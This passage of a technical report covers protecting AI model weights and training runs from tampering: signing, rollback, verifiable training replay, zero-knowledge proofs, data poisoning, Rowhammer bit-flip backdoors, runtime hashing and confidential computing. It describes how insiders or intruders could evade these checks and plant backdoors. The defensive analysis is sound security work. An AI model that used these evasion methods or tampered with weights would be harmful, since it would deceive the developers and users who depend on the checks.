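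With Sigstore, there is no lasting key to steal, so a thief has to take over the signer's login. This is still an improvement, because companies can protect logins with physical security keys, and every signature leaves an entry in the log. A developer that monitors the log can spot signatures it didn't make. Signing would also have limited the damage from the Hugging Face tokens that Lasso Security found, because a thief could have used a token to replace a model's files but would have needed a separate login to sign them.

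### Changes between the check and the load

A weight file can pass verification and still have been tampered with by the time the machine loads it. If hashing a 140 GB file takes a minute, an attacker with write access can alter the beginning while the verification program is still hashing the end. The program reports a match, and the model loader then reads the file again, including the altered bytes. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

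CoSAI advises verifying signatures immediately before loading, as well as after downloading. This leaves less time for someone to change the file between the check and the load, but doesn't prevent it. The loader can prevent it by reading the file into memory once, then hashing and loading that same copy. Alternatively, the file system can check each piece of the file against a hash tree every time a program reads it. Linux's fs-verity feature does this and also makes the file read-only.

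*Sentry* (2025) checks weights even later, by hashing them once they are in GPU memory. Frameworks such as TensorFlow scatter a model's layers across that memory, so Sentry hashes them in place and combines the hashes in a tree. The developer needs a reference hash of the weights as they appear in memory, because the loader may change their precision or layout from the version on disk. An attacker who can write to memory could still alter the weights after the check.

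Someone who controls the serving machine can also switch the check off. In the earlier example of a developer with 64 accounts, verifying signatures on loading would stop the three storage administrators from altering released weights unnoticed, as long as they couldn't sign files or change the verification software, but it wouldn't stop the four serving operators. One defence is to encrypt the weights and give the decryption key only to hardware that can prove it is running approved software. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has proposed an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest, which ties weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*), so it doesn't show that the protection works.

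### Rollback to an old model

A model's signature remains valid after the developer releases a better model. Suppose a developer finds a backdoor in version 7 and releases a clean version 8. An attacker who can write to the registry could put version 7 back, and every hash and signature would match. If users verify the signatures, signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, as CoSAI claims, but the distributor could still supply version 7.

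The usual defence in software updates is a signed statement of which version is current, with a version number and an expiry date. Each machine stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. The expiry date stops an attacker from hiding the new version by repeatedly sending the old statement. The Update Framework, an open design for secure software updates, works roughly this way. OMS signatures alone don't provide this protection. A developer would have to add it, for example through what CoSAI calls a *deployment policy*, which specifies which signers and models an organisation accepts.

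Developers sometimes need to restore an old version because a new one has a serious fault. A rule that refused all lower version numbers would prevent this. The developer could instead re-release the old weights under a new, higher number, with two people's approval. The log would then record who chose to restore them and when.

A signature check alone can't ensure that an interrupted training run resumes from the right checkpoint. If an attacker makes the run resume from a genuine checkpoint that is a week old, the signature will be valid, but the developer will lose a week of training. An attacker could also substitute a signed checkpoint from another experiment. To prevent both attacks, the signed statement should include the run's identity and the step number, and the training program should check them against a separately stored record before it resumes.

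### Quantized and merged models

Quantizing a model or merging two checkpoints produces a file with a new hash, so the original signature no longer applies. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this the "verifiability gap" in the supply chain for quantized models. If a developer signs the 16-bit weights and its customers run a 4-bit version that someone else made, the signature doesn't cover the weights the customers are using.

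Someone has to sign the converted file as well, along with a record of the original's hash, the conversion program and its settings. CoSAI calls this *signature chaining* and recommends a new signature after every fine-tune, quantization or similar change. The chain shows who claims to have done the conversion, but a dishonest converter could name the right original and still change a few extra weights.

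Conversion takes much less compute than training, so a second team can repeat it on a separate machine and compare hashes. This works well for a simple merge, such as averaging two checkpoints, if both teams do the arithmetic in the same order. With quantization, a tiny numerical difference between machines can change a rounded value, and therefore the hash. For example, if a program rounds to the nearest tenth, 0.2499 becomes 0.2 but 0.2501 becomes 0.3. Both teams could use the same software, hardware and any sample data the method needs, so that honest conversions match exactly. Otherwise, they would have to examine the differences one by one, and tolerating a few unexplained ones could let a small edit go undetected.

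Reproducing a conversion exactly doesn't prove that the converted model is safe. Simin Chen and colleagues showed in compiler experiments that a transformation nobody has tampered with can activate a dormant backdoor, and rounding the weights could plausibly do the same. The developer should therefore repeat its behavioural tests on the converted model.

### Provenance before behaviour

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models (introduced on Microsoft's security blog by Scovetta, 2026). It advises them to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security. The provenance check it recommends is a cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file a company received is the one the publisher released but doesn't establish how the publisher made the model.

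The guidance points out that someone may have modified or repackaged an open-weight model before a company downloads it. Fine-tuning, merging or compression can weaken a model's safeguards without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks, so good test results don't show that the company has the original. Checking the source and hash before testing also makes sense because a test result applies only to the file tested. If a company hashes the model first and records the hash with the results, it can later confirm that it is running the same model. Loading an untrusted file in some formats, such as the common Python format Pickle, can also run malicious code, so a company that tests a model before checking its source may already have been attacked.

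The main objection is that a publisher's signature offers little assurance if the publisher can't be trusted. Researchers at F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, raise this concern about Chinese open-weight models. They note that the developers mostly don't disclose their training data and that nothing guarantees the integrity of the training pipeline. This is a good reason to test signed models too, but the signature is still useful. If a test finds a backdoor in a signed model, the company knows that the file came from the publisher and that other users of the same release probably have the same backdoor. If the copy is unsigned, anyone who handled it could have added the backdoor.

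Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. A company that uses one anyway can hash the files on arrival, sign its own manifest and check the files against it from then on. This will catch changes made inside the company, but if someone tampered with the model before the download, the company will have signed the altered version.

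## Verifying that training ran as recorded

A hash check needs a known correct value, but a training run has none because nobody knows what the weights should be after, say, step 50,000 until they have been computed. Signing each checkpoint exposes later changes to it, but doesn't reveal altered code or undeclared data that affected the weights before signing.

A developer can instead check the calculation by repeating part of it. The weights and optimizer state before a step, together with the batch, code and random seeds, determine the weights after it, apart from small rounding differences. If the training program records all of these, someone with clean copies of the code and data can recompute part of the run and compare the result with the recorded checkpoints. For a developer that wants to release a checkpoint from an experiment, this takes much less computation than repeating the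 whole run. Recomputing 5% of the 21-day run behind Olmo 3.1 Think would take about a day on the same hardware.

Replay can also expose false logs. Tian Keyu's former colleagues allege that altered code at ByteDance doubled the size of each training step while logging normal values. If so, a replay using the logged settings and a fresh copy of PyTorch would have produced different weights than the original run did.

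### Recording a run and replaying parts of it

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a protocol meant to help the owner of a stolen model prove who trained it, and to check the work of untrusted machines that share a training job. The trainer saves the weights every k steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It then signs the record and publishes it in encrypted form, so that nobody else can claim it.

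The verifier first checks the initial weights. If the trainer says they were random, the verifier uses a statistical test to compare each layer's values with the distribution they should have come from. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs its own record. The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints. For every epoch (one pass through the data), it reruns the training behind the few largest changes and accepts the record if each rerun ends within distance δ of the recorded weights.

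The test of the initial weights is sensitive. In the experiments, ResNet-20, a small image classifier, failed it after seven training steps on average, and the larger ResNet-50 failed after one. But *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that an attacker can still pick a convenient starting point that looks random enough to pass. It proposes that the trainer commit in advance to a random seed, which fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data. This also stops an insider from training with many seeds and submitting the result they prefer, as long as the insider doesn't choose the seed.

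Storage limits how much of a large run a developer can record. Jia and colleagues count only the weights, but to replay a run that uses Adam, a verifier also needs the optimizer state. At 14 bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 980 GB per saved step. Saving every step of a 100,000-step run would take 98 PB. Saving every hundredth step would take about 980 TB and divide the run into 1,000 segments. Longer segments would save more space, but each would take longer to replay and give rounding differences more time to grow.

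### Why honest runs differ

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example of adding 10.02, about 13.1628 and 0.2 in two different orders. The 32-bit totals differ only in their last digits, but they fall on either side of a rounding boundary, so converting them to 16 bits gives about 23.391 for one and 23.375 for the other.

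A GPU splits each large calculation among thousands of threads. GPU models differ in how many processing units they have and how they divide the work, so they add the same numbers in different orders. Delays in reading memory can change the order too. Engineers can force a fixed order on one type of GPU, which usually slows the calculation, but this doesn't make two types use the same order.

Jia and colleagues measured these differences as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently from different initial weights. When they replayed a single step of ResNet-20's training, the result was off by about 0.001 of that distance. When they repeated the whole run with the same initial weights and batches, it was off by 0.955. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced this to 0.569, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.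 For ResNet-50 they didn't help. This is why a verifier replays short segments, and why the protocol needs the tolerance δ.

### What a tolerance lets through

Suppose a model has a billion weights and rounding error shifts each of them by one millionth when training is replayed. The Euclidean distance between the replayed and recorded weights is then √10⁹ × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.03. A tolerance that accepts this distance would also accept a record in which one weight is off by 0.03, about 30,000 times the rounding error, and the rest match exactly. Checking the largest difference in any single weight would catch that edit, but not small changes to many weights.

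Small changes can also add up across segments, because each replay starts from recorded weights that include any earlier deviations within the tolerance. After 1,000 segments, random and independent rounding errors would total only about 32 times the error in one segment, while deliberate changes of equal size in the same direction would total 1,000 times the change in one. Further training might shrink or magnify either total. A verifier could therefore look for differences that are consistently in the same direction.

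*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that these gaps were serious by producing false records that passed verification with a small fraction of the computation that training requires. A fixed tolerance was far too generous for small steps, and checking only the largest steps let a cheat predict which ones the verifier would replay. A tolerance that shrinks with the size of the step stopped every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues couldn't prove that it was the best possible, and they describe finding the best one as an open problem.

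Earlier work assumed an attacker who wanted to claim a model without paying to train it. An insider who tampers with a developer's run only needs to hide a change, since the developer pays for the training anyway. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, requiring a protocol to withstand an attacker with more computing power than the original run used.

### Making replays exact

Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance. In their method, the trainer calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each intermediate operation, which usually removes the tiny differences between GPUs. When a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that two GPUs could round it in different directions, the trainer records the direction and the auditor copies it. With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights when training ResNet-50 (23 million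 parameters) and fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million).

If honest results match exactly, the trainer and auditor can compare hashes instead of full training states. Storing a 32-byte hash for each of 100,000 steps takes 3.2 MB, compared with 98 petabytes for the full states. The auditor repeats the whole run and builds a hash tree of its checkpoints. If the root differs from the trainer's, a binary search finds the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then recomputes only the interval ending at that checkpoint to see who is wrong.

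The auditor still has to repeat the training run in 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower on most GPUs than the 16-bit arithmetic developers use for large models. Srivastava and colleagues designed the method for customers who hire an outside company to train a model, and whose auditor may have different hardware from that company. A developer checking its own run can avoid much of the problem of hardware differences by replaying the run on the same type of GPU. *OVIG* (2026) instead has a committee replay intervals of training on its own devices. Everything except the device stays fixed, so hardware is the only legitimate source of differences.

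### How many segments to replay

Most verifiers will replay a sample. If an attacker has altered one segment out of 1,000 and the verifier replays 50 at random, the chance of catching it is 5%. If the attacker has altered 20, the chance that all 50 replays miss them is

(980/1000) × (979/999) × … × (931/951) ≈ 35.5%,

so the verifier catches at least one about 64.5% of the time. The same calculation gives these chances of detection, assuming that a replay always exposes an altered segment:

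| Altered segments out of 1,000 | 50 replayed | 200 replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 22.7% | 67.3% |
| 20 | 64.5% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

Sampling therefore works well against tampering that lasts, such as an extra term in the loss, because replaying almost any segment will reveal it. But a single edit to the weights in the middle of a run alters only one segment, so the verifier would have to replay 990 of the 1,000 segments to have a 99% chance of catching it.

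The trainer must not know in advance which segments the verifier will choose. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the trainer hashes each epoch's checkpoints into a tree and publishes the root. The verifier then draws segments using a random value that didn't exist when the root was published. After each draw, the trainer keeps only the chosen segments, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in the experiments. But if the total number of draws is fixed, a cheating trainer who sees them epoch by epoch can count how many remain.

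Large language models are trained on much of their data only once, so keeping one epoch of checkpoints could mean keeping nearly all of them. A developer could instead publish a root every day. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the starting states of 50 chosen segments would take up 49 terabytes, plus the space for the current day's checkpoints.

### Tests that avoid replay

Models briefly memorise the data they have just been trained on. Choi and colleagues use this to check whether a model was trained on the data in its record. They subtract the model's loss on a training example from its average loss on validation text. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models (70 million and 1 billion parameters), this difference rose most at the first checkpoint after the model was trained on the example.

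The test also gives an upper limit on how much of the recorded data the trainer skipped. By definition, 10% of validation examples fall in the lowest tenth of validation jumps. Examples the trainer skipped should behave like validation examples, so about 10% of them should fall there too. If only 2% of a segment's examples fall there, the trainer can have skipped at most 2/10, or 20%, of the segment. The calculation needs only a small sample of the data. The checks and a few replays together can use as little as 1.3% of the original run's computing.

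The test can miss training data that was left out of the record, because a model that also trained on some poisoned documents will still have memorised everything in the record. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that any verifier that uses much less compute than the original run will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points, and 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows all the data before training. A developer could record the model's answers and their rewards, then replay the weight updates from that record. This would need a separate check that the model produced the answers and that the approved reward code scored them.

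Nguyen and colleagues tried another substitute for replay, using statistics of each gradient. The verifier trains its own reference model with the same settings and looks for steps in the submitted run whose statistics seem abnormal by comparison. One statistic is the squared mean of the gradient's entries, divided by the sum of that squared mean and the variance. If an attacker reverses the sign of a fraction s of the entries, the mean is multiplied by 1 − 2s and the statistic by roughly (1 − 2s)². Reversing a quarter of the entries cuts the statistic to about a quarter of its normal value, which is easy to notice, but reversing 1% cuts it by only about 4%.

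None of the statistical detectors could identify fabricated runs that copied the statistics of genuine training, but replaying segments caught them. Replay also accounted for most of the system's accuracy against the attacks tested. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, mostly because the statistical detectors needed a reference run. Replaying the chosen segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. The models tested had at most 500,000 parameters. For a frontier model, a reference run would mean paying for the training twice, so a developer would do better to spend the money on more replays.

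### A signed record of every update

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) report the largest demonstration so far, in which they trained language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their system writes a signed record of every update, containing a hash of the batch and fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update. Each record also depends on the previous one. The fingerprints after one update must match those before the next, so even a single edit to the weights between updates, which sampling would probably miss, should cause a mismatch.

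Hashing the complete weights at every step would slow training too much, so the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the small result to produce a fingerprint. Some changes to the weights would leave the fingerprint the same, but Liu and Sharma prove that such changes can't be confined to a few weights. They also tried to train a model with 100 million parameters to change its behaviour without changing its fingerprint, but the fingerprint still detected every altered model in their results.

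A fingerprint shows that the weights are continuous from one record to the next, but not that the update between them was correct, so the system also replays 1% of updates while training continues. It captures the compiled program for an update, which computes the new weights and optimizer state from only the current weights, optimizer state and batch, so the system can repeat the update exactly. If an attacker alters n updates, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance is 1% for a single altered update and 92% if 250 poisoned documents each replace declared data in a different update.

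In tests that replaced, added or removed training data, the system detected nearly every attack that earlier research suggests is large enough to poison a model. The memorisation test did badly on added data, as its design would suggest. For the 2-billion-parameter model, trained on two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Nobody has shown what the overhead would be on thousands of GPUs.

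The working version's security also depends on a program that runs on the trainer's machine and holds the signing secrets. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that an attacker can't extract or imitate it. Cryptographers have repeatedly broken this kind of disguise in other products, and an insider who administers the training machines would have plenty of time to try. A developer could make the assumption safer by running the program on hardware that the training team can't access.

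### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replay requires the verifier to see the data, code and weights. A developer's own security team can have that access, but a regulator or competitor usually can't. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a trainer convince someone that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. The trainer first publishes a *commitment* to the data and weights, a short value that fixes them without disclosing them. The proof then shows that the committed data and starting weights lead to the committed result. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation, and the proof covers every step rather than a sample, so a single false step would make it fail.

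The difficulty is that the proof takes a long time to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one update of VGG-11, an image classifier, on a batch of 16 images. At that speed, 600,000 updates would take 25 years. Liu and Sharma cite a newer system that needs less than a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a 32-billion-parameter model would need up to 53 minutes per update, before allowing for larger batches.

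Researchers have responded by reducing what has to be proved. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) suggests starting with forms of fine-tuning that train a small add-on and leave the main model unchanged, because the proof then has to cover far fewer changes. Software can then combine the proofs of individual steps into a single certificate for the run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer proves once that the committed data produced the committed weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the data or the model and get answers without seeing either.

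*zkLLMPoT* (2026) goes further and doesn't verify individual training steps. It proves that the committed weights achieve a stated score on chosen text, so the computation required doesn't depend on the length of the training run. For detecting tampering, this "proof of training" is closer to a signed benchmark result. A model with a dormant backdoor could achieve the stated score, and the proof would still be valid.

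### Data that was already poisoned

Even a perfect replay of every training step, like a provenance record, cannot detect data that was poisoned before it was recorded. The replay would match exactly, and a complete zero-knowledge proof would also succeed, because it would correctly show that the model came from that data. These checks would also miss a biased reward function that had passed code review. Nguyen and colleagues state that their system checks whether a run followed its stated plan, not how the scientist arrived at the plan.

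Banerjee and Aarne note that poisoned examples leave no obvious trace in the finished model. They also cite a study of 24 models in which larger models learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did, so developers can't count on a model's size to protect it.

If an investigator identifies the poisoned documents, the training record shows when the model first saw one. The developer can go back to the last checkpoint before that and train again without the poisoned documents. This saves a lot of work if they were all in a late stage, such as fine-tuning. But if 250 of them were scattered at random through pre-training, the first would appear on average 1/251 of the way through, which is less than ten hours into a 100-day run, and the developer would have to repeat almost everything.

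## Checking weights in memory while the model runs

After a serving machine loads a model's weights into memory, that copy can change while the signed file still matches its hash. A model can stay loaded for weeks, so a check at loading time is weak evidence that the weights in use weeks later are unaltered.

Hardware faults, like privileged software, can change the loaded copy. Memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge, and a fault can flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0 without any program writing to that bit. Some attackers can cause these faults deliberately.

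Banerjee and Aarne count tampering during deployment as a breach of integrity. The OWASP AI Exchange calls it "direct runtime model poisoning" in *Runtime conventional security threats*. It lists runtime model integrity as a control, which involves protecting the stored weights with access control, checksums and encryption. OWASP adds that a *trusted execution environment* can help. This is the protected area of a machine that confidential computing relies on. OWASP doesn't suggest how often to check the weights or estimate the cost. It also mentions only storage, although the threat concerns the live system, so a developer could follow the guidance exactly and never check the copy in memory.

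*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) describes a similar gap in cloud services. It lists the protections, such as signing, access control and container checks, in the documentation of five services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and concludes that these mainly cover the period before deployment. The documentation dates from 2023, so the services may have changed.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

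FP16, a common 16-bit format, stores a number as one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. If e is the exponent field, read as a whole number, and m is the fraction field, the size of an ordinary weight is

2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024).

A weight of 0.015625, or 2⁻⁶, has e = 9 and m = 0. Flipping a single bit changes it as follows:

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01564 |
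| Highest fraction bit | 0.02344 |
| Sign bit | −0.015625 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0078125 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1,024 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to e, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Nearly all the weights in a typical network are between −2 and 2, so they have a 0 in that position. Many language models use another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits, so the same flip multiplies a weight by 2¹²⁸. One such weight can dominate the sum it contributes to, and later layers then work from the wrong result.

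Quantized weights are less fragile than floating-point weights. An 8-bit integer ranges from −128 to 127, so flipping one bit changes it by at most 128 steps.

### How few flips are enough

In 2019, Sanghyun Hong and colleagues simulated flipping single bits in image classifiers. According to *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), they showed that one flip in the highest exponent bit could reduce accuracy by up to 99%, and that almost half of the weights were vulnerable. In the same year, Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues attacked a quantized version of ResNet-18, an image classifier. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, whereas flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point. An attacker therefore gains a lot from knowing the weights, especially if the model is quantized.

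Both teams studied how flips affect the model, not how to produce them in a GPU's memory. An attacker can cause flips through *Rowhammer*, an effect in which very frequent access to some memory cells disturbs the charge in neighbouring ones. This lets a program change data it has no permission to write. GPUHammer was the first demonstration on a discrete NVIDIA GPU, the A6000 workstation card. Lin and colleagues found only eight flips in the part of the memory they searched, and used four of them against five image classifiers with FP16 weights. Two flips landed on the highest exponent bit and reduced average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%. The other two landed on fraction bits and made almost no difference.

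These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, with each attempt hitting a different weight. With one of the damaging flips, the average model lost over 99% of its accuracy within eight attempts. The attack also failed against models with 32-bit weights, because none of the flips hit that format's highest exponent bit.

Bit flips that add a specific behaviour are more worrying for integrity than flips that destroy a model's accuracy, which a developer would soon notice. Zachary Coalson and colleagues report that at most 25 flips can make a language model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Xiang Li and colleagues report that a single flip can put a backdoor into a neural network. In 2023, Jianshuo Dong and colleagues combined flips with training tampering by training models that behaved normally but were, on average, one flip away from a malicious version.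 The file's hashes and signatures would match, and testing before the flip would find no active backdoor.

A Rowhammer attacker has to run a program on the GPU that holds the weights. GPUHammer assumes that several customers share the GPU and that its error correction is off. A developer that serves its own model on its own machines may have no outsiders running programs there, but it may have employees or AI agents who can run jobs on the same hardware. An operator with administrator rights on the serving machines doesn't need Rowhammer, because they can overwrite the weights directly.

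Bits also flip by accident. Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 training run to silent data corruption, in which hardware produces wrong values without reporting an error.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each block of data. When a program reads the block, the hardware recomputes those bits and compares them with the stored ones. The usual scheme can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. If three flip, the hardware may treat the result as a single error, change the wrong bit and continue running with corrupted data.

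Error correction is a good defence against accidents, which mostly affect one bit at a time. GPUHammer found that it slowed machine learning tasks on the A6000 by 3% to 10%, and the extra bits take up about 6.5% of the card's memory. Data-centre GPUs such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100 have error correction built into their memory chips.

Error correction is less reliable against deliberate flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000 with error correction off, compared with 16 in the earlier work. With error correction on, the researchers searched about 1% of the card's memory and caused 94 errors that the hardware could detect but not repair, plus one silent corruption. NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defence. After the researchers reported their results in April 2026, NVIDIA asked them to delay publication until 25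 August, when it planned to release a security notice.

The three other workstation cards the researchers tested also produced bit flips, but cards with newer or different kinds of memory did not. The cards without flips included GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, the kind in the A100 and H100 GPUs that developers use to run large models. This is only partly reassuring, because flips were also rare on the A6000 until the researchers improved their technique.

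An administrator can watch the GPU's count of corrected errors for a sudden rise, but GPUThor found that this counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops increasing. The hardware also reported the silent corruption as a corrected error, so the counter would not show that the data was wrong.

Error correction does not protect the weights against a privileged program, because the memory computes matching check bits for any value the program writes. To detect such a change, the developer has to compare the weights with a trusted reference from outside the memory.

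### Hashing the loaded weights again

The most direct check repeats the comparison from loading time. A program reads the weights from memory, hashes them and sends the result to another machine, which holds the reference hash. If the two hashes differ, the developer takes the serving machine out of use, keeps a copy of its memory for investigators and reloads the weights from the signed file. *Development-time threats* recommends recording checksums or fingerprints of the approved weights after training. These can serve as the reference if the loader keeps the weights in the same format. Otherwise, the developer needs a reference for the weights as they appear in memory, as with Sentry.

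If the program checks the weights every T minutes and someone makes a lasting change at a random moment, the next check comes T/2 minutes later on average and T minutes later at most. With hourly checks, a service that answers 1,000 requests a minute would give an average of 30,000 answers from altered weights before anyone found out. A failed check doesn't show when the change happened, so the developer has to treat all 60,000 answers since the last successful check as suspect.

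More frequent checks use more processor time. At the speeds estimated earlier for ordinary processors, hashing 140 GB of weights takes 50 to 100 seconds. An hourly check would occupy a processor for about 1.4% to 2.8% of the time, and a check every five minutes for 17% to 33%. GPUs can hash faster, but this leaves less GPU time for users' requests.

If an attacker changes the weights just after one check and restores them before the next, periodic hashing will never find the change, however strong the hash function is. An attacker may need the altered weights only for a single conversation. Checking at unpredictable times helps somewhat. If checks come at random, on average once every T minutes, the chance that at least one falls within a change lasting L minutes is

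1 − e^(−L/T).

If checks run at random times, averaging one an hour, the chance of catching a five-minute change is about 8%. If the attacker makes 20 such changes, the chance of catching at least one rises to 81%. Random timing therefore works better against an attacker who wants to use the altered weights repeatedly than against one who needs them once.

A developer could instead spread the work out by hashing one sixtieth of the weights every minute. Detecting a lasting change would still take 30 minutes on average, but there would be no hourly burst of work. If the order is fixed, an attacker who knows it can restore each part just before the program checks it, so the program should shuffle the order for each pass through the weights.

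Reinforcement learning needs a different reference for every update, because the machines that generate answers may receive new weights after each training step. The trainer could send a signed hash with each new set. Without one, a change to the weights on a generating machine could affect the answers and therefore the next update, even if the trainer's own copy was intact.

### Small checksums during each calculation

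A program that checks the weights whenever the model uses them leaves an attacker much less time to change and restore them. Hashing all the weights that often would be too slow, so researchers have tried faster checksums. In 2021, Jingtao Li and colleagues published RADAR, which divides the weights of a layer into groups and stores a two-bit signature for each group.

In a simplified version of RADAR, a group of four 8-bit weights, 20, −35, 70 and 10, adds up to 65. To get the group's signature, the program divides the sum by 128, rounds down and takes the remainder after division by 4, which gives 0. If an attacker flips the highest bit of the first weight, 20 becomes −108, the sum becomes −63 and the signature becomes 3, so the program detects the change. But if the attacker also flips the highest bit of the second weight, −35 becomes 93, the sum returns to 65 and the signature matches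 again. RADAR makes such pairs hard to find by using a secret key and mixing weights from different parts of a layer in each group.

RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of ten deliberately chosen bit flips in ResNet-18. It then set the weights in the affected groups to zero, which brought accuracy back from below 1% to above 69%. In a simulation, the check added less than 1% to the time per calculation. The signatures would take about 34 MB of storage for a model with 70 billion weights in groups of 512.

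RADAR is fast because it checks for large changes that damage accuracy, but it can miss small ones. In the example, changing the first weight from 20 to 30 raises the sum to 75 and leaves the signature at 0. An attacker who knows the key and the groups, and can write any value, can also hide a large change by adjusting a second weight to restore the sum. An attacker who makes large changes without knowing the key and the groups has roughly a one in four chance of leaving each altered group's signature unchanged, so ten altered groups would all pass only about once in a million attempts.

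HASHTAG, published in the same year by Mojan Javaheripi and Farinaz Koushanfar, hashes the layers where bit flips do the most damage to accuracy and checks them while the model runs. Checking only these layers takes less computation, but an attacker may hide a backdoor elsewhere. The Lazarus attack edits neurons that have little effect on ordinary predictions, so a check of only the most sensitive layers could miss those edits. Occasionally hashing all the weights would be slower but would cover the remaining layers.

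### Who checks the checker

Like the signature check at loading, these programs normally run on the machine they check, so an intruder who controls that machine can switch them off or fake their results. If the other machine expects a hash, the intruder can send the correct one from storage.

A second machine that checks the weights can stop an intruder from reusing an old answer by sending a fresh random number each time and asking for a hash of that number together with the weights. But the intruder can keep an unaltered copy of the weights on disk and hash that copy while the model runs on the altered one. For a 140 GB model, the copy takes up only 140 GB of disk space.

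GPUThor describes an attack in which an ordinary GPU program with no special privileges gained full administrator control of the host machine, even with error correction on. In some cases the GPU detected the error, but the attack finished in the roughly ten milliseconds before the GPU shut down the affected programs. The researchers didn't alter any model's weights this way, but someone with that level of control could alter both the weights and the program that checks them. A reliable check therefore has to depend on something the host's administrator can't change.

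### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing keeps the host's administrator out of the memory in which the model runs. An earlier edition of the OWASP AI Exchange lists it among new security controls for AI, whereas it treats runtime model integrity as conventional IT security. To find out whether a distant machine is really using this protection and running the right software, a developer uses *remote attestation*:

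1. As the protected area starts, the hardware hashes its firmware and initial software. It stores these hashes, called measurements, where the software can't overwrite them.
2. A verifier on another machine sends a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the number and the measurements with a private key. The chip's manufacturer has certified the matching public key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the approved values. If they match, it can release the key that decrypts the weights.

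The processor and the GPU each produce their own report, and the verifier needs both. The GPU's report covers its firmware and security settings.

These measurements don't normally include the weights, because the software loads them after it starts. An attested report that lists only firmware and software therefore doesn't show which model the machine is running. The developer can set up the approved software to hash the weights as it loads them, and either refuse any that don't match the signed manifest or add their hash to a later report. The verifier can trust that hash because the hardware has measured the program that computed it.

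Even a report that includes the weights describes them only as they were when loaded. After that, the developer relies on the hardware to keep other programs out of the protected area. A bug in the approved software could still let an intruder in, and memory can fail, so it makes sense to hash the weights again from inside the protected area. An intruder who controls only the host can stop that check from running but can't make it report success.

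NVIDIA's confidential computing also assigns whole GPUs to one virtual machine. Lin and colleagues conclude in *GPUHammer* that this would stop their attack, because the attacker's data could no longer be next to the victim's in memory. They didn't test whether other Rowhammer attacks would work there.

The slowdown is small for large models. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that most typical language model requests took less than 7% longer on NVIDIA's H100. The delay came mainly from moving data between the processor and the GPU, so it was close to zero for larger models and longer texts, where the GPU spends more of its time computing. These tests covered serving models, not training them. Training across thousands of GPUs moves far more data between machines, so the slowdown may be larger.

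In the earlier example of a developer with 64 accounts, attestation could stop the four serving operators from altering the loaded weights on their own, as long as none of them can log in to the protected area or approve new software for it. The people who approve that software would then need the same two-person rule as those who approve releases.

Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server's hardware can defeat confidential computing protections on Intel and AMD processors. Both companies replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. A developer that uses confidential computing to protect against its own staff should therefore also control who can enter the data centre, and should not give the same people access to both the machines and their software.

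### Measuring power consumption

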